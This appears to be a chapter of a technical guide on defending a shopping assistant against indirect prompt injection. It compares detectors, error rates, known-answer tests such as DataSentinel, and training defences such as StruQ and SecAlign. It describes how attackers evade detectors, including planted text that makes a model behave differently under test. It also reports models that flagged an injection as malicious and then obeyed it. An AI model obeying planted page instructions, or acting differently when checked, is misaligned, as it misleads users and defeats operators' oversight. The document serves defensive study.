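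Like PhantomLint, which compares versions of a document, a detector can find hidden text on a web page by comparing what the model would receive with what a browser displays. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to visitors, so they suggest using invisibility as a warning sign. The comparison misses injections in plain view, and it raises many false alarms because ordinary pages hide menus, collapsed answers and text for screen readers. The shop can avoid deciding which hidden text is malicious by giving the model only what the browser displays. The model might miss a few specifications from a collapsed section, but that seems a minor loss.

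An operator can also run one detector on several versions of a page. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-page detectors, uses three text versions and in one measure counts an attack as caught if the detector flags any of them. This never lowers the detection rate, but it can increase false alarms. If each version has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can reach 3%.

### Perplexity filters

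A perplexity filter looks for gibberish, such as many optimised strings. It takes a text and returns a number that is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr[x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}]\right)$$

The operator flags any text above a chosen threshold.

Suppose page 4 has 500 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, and its owner adds a 20-token string with a perplexity of about 8,100. The negative log-probabilities average 3 for the prose and 9 for the string, so the whole page has a perplexity of $\exp\left(\frac{500 \times 3 + 20 \times 9}{520}\right) \approx 25$, which is unremarkable. A detector that measured every run of 20 tokens separately would find the string but also flag more product codes, tables and foreign words.

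The perplexity filter cannot catch fluent instructions, because a polite request to recommend the Corvo is about as predictable as the rest of a product page. Wang and colleagues, whose ObliInjection attack works in any page order, report that they could also adapt their optimised text to get past a perplexity filter.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes a passage and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator treats passages that score above a threshold, often 0.5, as injections. Most of these classifiers are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks.

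The detectors' published error rates vary widely. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's Prompt Guard at low false-positive rates. *DataSentinel* (2025), which introduces a rival detector, tested Prompt Guard on seven ordinary language tasks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) used passages like those a RAG application retrieves, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used about 105,000 samples from several datasets.

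| Detector | Tested in | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | *PromptShield* | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection* | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Prompt Guard | *DataSentinel* | 100% | 60–100% |
| Protect AI | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection* | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Protect AI | *When Benchmarks Lie* | 8% (indirect injections) | 4.2% |
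| Deepset | *When Benchmarks Lie* | 99.8% | 82.4% |

The tests used different texts, and some also counted different Prompt Guard labels, but a developer who read only one test could still easily choose the wrong detector. Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate in Meta's own evaluation, but 12.8% at the same rate in *PromptShield*'s test.

Prompt Guard raises false alarms on retrieved passages because documentation is full of commands. A product page might include instructions to fill a kettle to the line and keep the lid closed, and a classifier that is given only that page can't easily tell whether they are meant for the buyer or the model. The RAG study's own detector, which also takes the user's question into account, caught about 99% of attacks with less than half of Protect AI's false-positive rate. But this result comes from the developers' own test, and the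 table shows how badly such results can carry over.

Asking a general language model whether a passage contains an injection is no more dependable. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four wordings of this question on about 10,000 texts. One wording caught 11% of the indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) points out that most evaluations test a detector on texts from the same collection as its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) avoided this by running fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to agents, taken from two benchmarks. The share of harmless texts flagged ranged from none to over 90%. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one benchmark usually did so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but a detector's rank by attacks caught on one benchmark was a poor predictor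 of its rank on the other.

These were agent benchmarks, so the exact rates may not apply to a shopping assistant. But the kettle shop can measure its own false-positive rate fairly easily by running a detector on a few thousand of its ordinary pages. It can't measure the detection rate in the same way, because it doesn't know what the next attack will look like.

### What a false-positive rate means in practice

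Write $\pi$ for the share of pages that contain an injection, $t$ for the share of those pages that the detector catches, and $f$ for its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of injections and flags only 0.1% of harmless pages, which is better than any classifier in the table. In a collection like the one Khodayari and colleagues searched, with 9,676 injected pages among 1.2 billion, it would find about 8,700 of them and flag 1.2 million harmless pages, so only 0.7% of its alarms would be correct. If one page in 100 contained an injection, about 90% of its alarms would be correct.

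Real detectors do worse. If one page in 100 contained an injection, 11% of the alarms from Protect AI's classifier would be correct, and 1.3% of those from Prompt Guard, based on the rates from the RAG study.

An application that reads several pages per question has more chances of a false alarm. At a 7% false-positive rate, $1 - 0.93^5 \approx 30\%$ of questions to the kettle assistant would trigger at least one false alarm from its five pages. Long pages have the same problem if the detector divides them into short windows and flags the page when any window looks suspicious. With $N$ independent windows and a false-positive rate of $p$ for each one, the rate for the page is

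$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. A rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate per window of $1 - 0.99^{1/402}$, or about one in 40,000.

The 98% is probably too high, because a new window starts about every five words, so neighbouring windows probably share most of their text and produce the same errors. But the false-positive rate of the paper's own detector did rise with document length at the default threshold, even though the detector ranked injected documents above clean ones almost perfectly at every length tested. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using documents as long as those the application will process.

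How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the application does next. If the shop has a person read every flagged page, even a 0.1% false alarm rate may be too high. If the code automatically replaces the page with the next search result, 1% may do little harm, unless the missing page is the magazine's test. Removing only the suspicious passage is safer, because anyone can post a review with an obvious injection in it, and a filter that then removed all of page 5 would also remove the complaints about the Corvo's lid.

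### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness for planted instructions as the test. The operator gives a language model a small task with a secret answer, such as repeating a random seven-letter code, followed by the suspect text, which the model should ignore. If the reply contains the code, the text passes. If the code is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. Write $g$ for the model, $s_k$ for the instruction to repeat code $k$, and $x$ for the suspect text:

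$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{clean} & \text{if } k \text{ appears in } g(s_k \oplus x) \\ \text{injected} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shop would run this test on each page separately, so an alarm would also identify the page.

The test needs a gullible model. A model that ignored every planted instruction would always repeat the code and never raise an alarm. DataSentinel is a version that makes the model more gullible on purpose. Its training has two alternating steps:

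1. A program searches for a string that makes an injected text pass the test while still fooling the application's model.
2. Training changes the detection model so that it loses the code when it reads those injected texts, but still repeats it when it reads clean ones.

With $\ell$ for the error in reproducing the code, $x_c$ for an injected text and $x_t$ for a clean one, step 2 minimises

$$-\ell(k, g(s_k \oplus x_c)) + \beta\, \ell(k, g(s_k \oplus x_t))$$

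The number $\beta$ sets how much false alarms matter compared with missed attacks.

In the paper's tests on seven language tasks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the samples of any existing attack and raised almost no false alarms, while ordinary known-answer detection wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task. DataSentinel also caught every sample of PLeak, the automated prompt-stealing attack, and of an attack that makes the application refuse. It did much worse on the requests that Yang and colleagues collected, so its success probably depends on how the request works.

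The paper also tested DataSentinel against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the detector works. It missed at most 6% of these attacks in every setting but one. It missed 87% when the application's job was to judge the sentiment of a text and the attacker wanted a false sentiment label. In that setting, the attacker can mislead the model into giving the wrong label without including an instruction, and the misleading text doesn't stop the detection model from repeating the code.

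Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) have since found a stronger attack, described in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*. The test instruction and the suspect text share one input, so planted text can tell the model to behave one way in the test and another in the real application. Detection rates fell as low as 1.5%, and the attacker's task succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attack needed no optimisation and no access to a model's internal numbers. It worked particularly well on detectors like DataSentinel, because a model that follows planted instructions more readily also follows instructions about how to behave in a test.

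Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used an automated search to make a sentiment classifier perform spam detection instead, or the reverse, without triggering DataSentinel. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Both tasks involved only text.

Speed is a smaller concern. On an old graphics processor, a DataSentinel check took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the application's own answer. The kettle shop would need five checks per question, which would take about 8 seconds if run one after another. It could reduce the delay by running them at the same time or using a smaller detection model.

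### What zero successes in 100 runs proves

Many of the error rates in the DataSentinel paper are 0.00. Vendors and developers also often report that no attack succeeded in testing. Such a result sets an upper limit on the true rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If an attack really succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent runs is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when

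$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

At 95% confidence, 100 failed attempts in a row rule out a true success rate above roughly 3%. For larger numbers of runs $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$. A developer who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs without a success.

A limit of 3% may be acceptable if a successful attack produces a poem about kettles, but less so if it produces a false invoice. If 10,000 shoppers asked questions that led to Corvo's page, zero successes in 100 test runs would be compatible with almost 300 altered answers.

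The same reasoning applies to false alarms. DataSentinel wrongly flagged one of 700 clean texts (100 for each of seven tasks), so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, if one page in 100 contained an injection, about 40% of its alarms would be false even if it caught every injection.

The limit also applies only to the attacks that the runs sampled. A hundred runs of one prompt give a good estimate for that prompt but almost no information about the next one. Choosing 100 different prompts from an old collection is better, but the formula holds only if the next attack comes from the same collection, and attackers can keep trying until something works.

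### Making the model less obedient

A developer can also try to make the model ignore instructions in pages instead of filtering the pages. The easiest way is to mark the untrusted text by putting a marker before and after each page and stating in the system prompt that anything between the markers is information, not an instruction. Spotlighting is one such method. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the pages. Marking and sandwiching both help with some attacks but not all, as Pandey and Bhujang's log-sorting experiment showed for marking.

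StruQ, short for "structured queries", uses a program to put the developer's instruction and the untrusted data into separate parts of a fixed format. It also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data part contains instructions, so that the model learns to follow only those in the instruction part.

SecAlign trains on pairs of replies. For the same doctored input $x$, the good reply $y^+$ does the user's task and the bad reply $y^-$ does the attacker's. Write $P$ for the probabilities of the model in training and $P_0$ for those of the original model. Training minimises

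$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model should prefer one reply to the other. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable, and the bad one less so, than in the original model. In the kettle shop, $y^+$ would be an impartial comparison and $y^-$ a reply that obeys page 4.

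An instruction hierarchy applies the same idea to several levels of authority. Providers train a model to prioritise the developer's system prompt over the user's message, and both over retrieved text. This works only if the application labels its text correctly. If the kettle assistant's code pastes the five pages into the shopper's message, the model may give those pages the shopper's authority, as it does with the prompt in a "Summarize with AI" link.

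Nasr and colleagues tested several of these defences against known attacks and then against attacks they had adapted to each defence:

| Defence | Application | Success of known attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Agent | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Agent | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Agent | 2% | 96% |
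| StruQ | Text-only | – | Every case tested |

StruQ is the only test in the table limited to text output. The attacks in it tried to make the model print a fixed word instead of the right answer, which is closer to format breaking than to a subtly biased summary. The agent tests required a model to take a harmful action. Corvo's maker only needs a different name in one field, which may be easier to get, so success rates from the agent tests don't transfer directly.

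The same researchers attacked four trained detectors and got past three of them, including Protect AI's and Prompt Guard, more than 90% of the time. PIGuard did best, but let 71% of the attacks through. They concluded that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks but can't stop a determined attacker.

These are worst-case results. The automated attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt and could use it to improve the next one. A kettle maker wouldn't get that score from the shop, but if the shop used a public detector, it could test its text on its own copy. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who had less information about the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

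Two other results are more relevant to text-only applications. The DataSentinel paper tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign on detecting hateful text, while an attacker tried to make them judge sentiment instead. Among the texts that had got past a known-answer check, only 5% made the StruQ model do the attacker's task, and 4% the SecAlign model. But accuracy on the real task fell from 65% to 45% for StruQ and from 70% to 50% for SecAlign, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The defences mostly kept the attacker from getting the desired output, but the user still got poor answers. Wang and colleagues report that neither method adequately stopped ObliInjection, which they tested on tasks such as summarising reviews.

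Google combines several of these methods in Gmail and Docs. According to Gavish, fixed rules can block a new attack quickly while engineers retrain classifiers, rewrite the prompts of model-based detectors and harden Gemini itself. Some of the rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, apply only to agents. Cleaning web addresses also helps text-only applications, because it can stop an image link from leaking a conversation.

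### Passing on numbers instead of text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, propose a more reliable barrier. One model reads the untrusted text and can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. A second model makes the decisions and never reads the text. In their shopping example, the first model turns each review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Instructions hidden in a review can't reach the second model because a number can't contain them. The attacks in their three case studies never succeeded.

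The case studies are of agents, and an attack counted as successful if it took over the agent's task. With a shopping assistant, an attacker may want only a false number. Planted text can still make the first model give the Corvo's review full marks, as Keuper's planted sentences did with paper ratings. The design limits the damage if the first model reads each page separately, because page 4 can then raise the Corvo's score but can't lower the Arden's or hide what the magazine found. The summary would be less useful, though, because the shop would have to write it from scores and fixed choices.

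### Text that persuades without instructing

Suppose page 4 contains no instruction, only a false claim that the Corvo won the magazine's test. The claim matches no known attack phrase, is visible to any visitor and has ordinary perplexity. A classifier trained to recognise commands has no command to detect. In a known-answer test, the detection model reads the claim and still repeats the code, so the page passes.

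Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help much either. StruQ and SecAlign teach it to treat page 4 as data, but a shopping assistant is supposed to use that data. If it ignored everything the manufacturer said, it would also miss the Corvo's price and capacity. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude content that merely misleads a model from their threat model, because it doesn't change the model's task.

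This leaves many attacks uncovered. Persuasion alone raised recommendations in Paeng's earbud tests, and an injection filter had little effect on Li and colleagues' false-risk documents. DataSentinel's 87% miss rate has the same cause.

A better detector of instructions may therefore lead sellers to make false claims instead, which are harder to filter. The shop could reduce the effect of these claims by having the assistant attribute the manufacturer's claims to the manufacturer and prefer independent tests where the two conflict. This would help whether or not a claim was written for a language model.

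### Noticing an injection and obeying it anyway

Models can also point out injections without being asked. In the 5,200 summaries that Khodayari and colleagues collected, the models did so in 838 (16%). The two closed models pointed out an injection in 25% of their summaries, and the smallest models in 5%. The true rates are probably higher, because some page formats had removed the injection before the model read the page.

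In six runs, the model identified the planted instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. Some of these models switched to German or adopted the style the page demanded, and others produced the requested output alongside a warning about the page. These six runs are a small share of the 838 warnings, but 7% of the 81 injections that worked. Obedience was easy to see in these cases, but if a model warned about a page and then described its product slightly too favourably, a reader might well have counted that as resistance.

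The kettle assistant's reply format has no field for a warning. The developer could add a yes-or-no field in which the model reports a suspected injection. If the field is yes, the code should discard the whole reply and query the model again without the suspicious passage, because the recommendation may still be compromised even when the model reports the injection.
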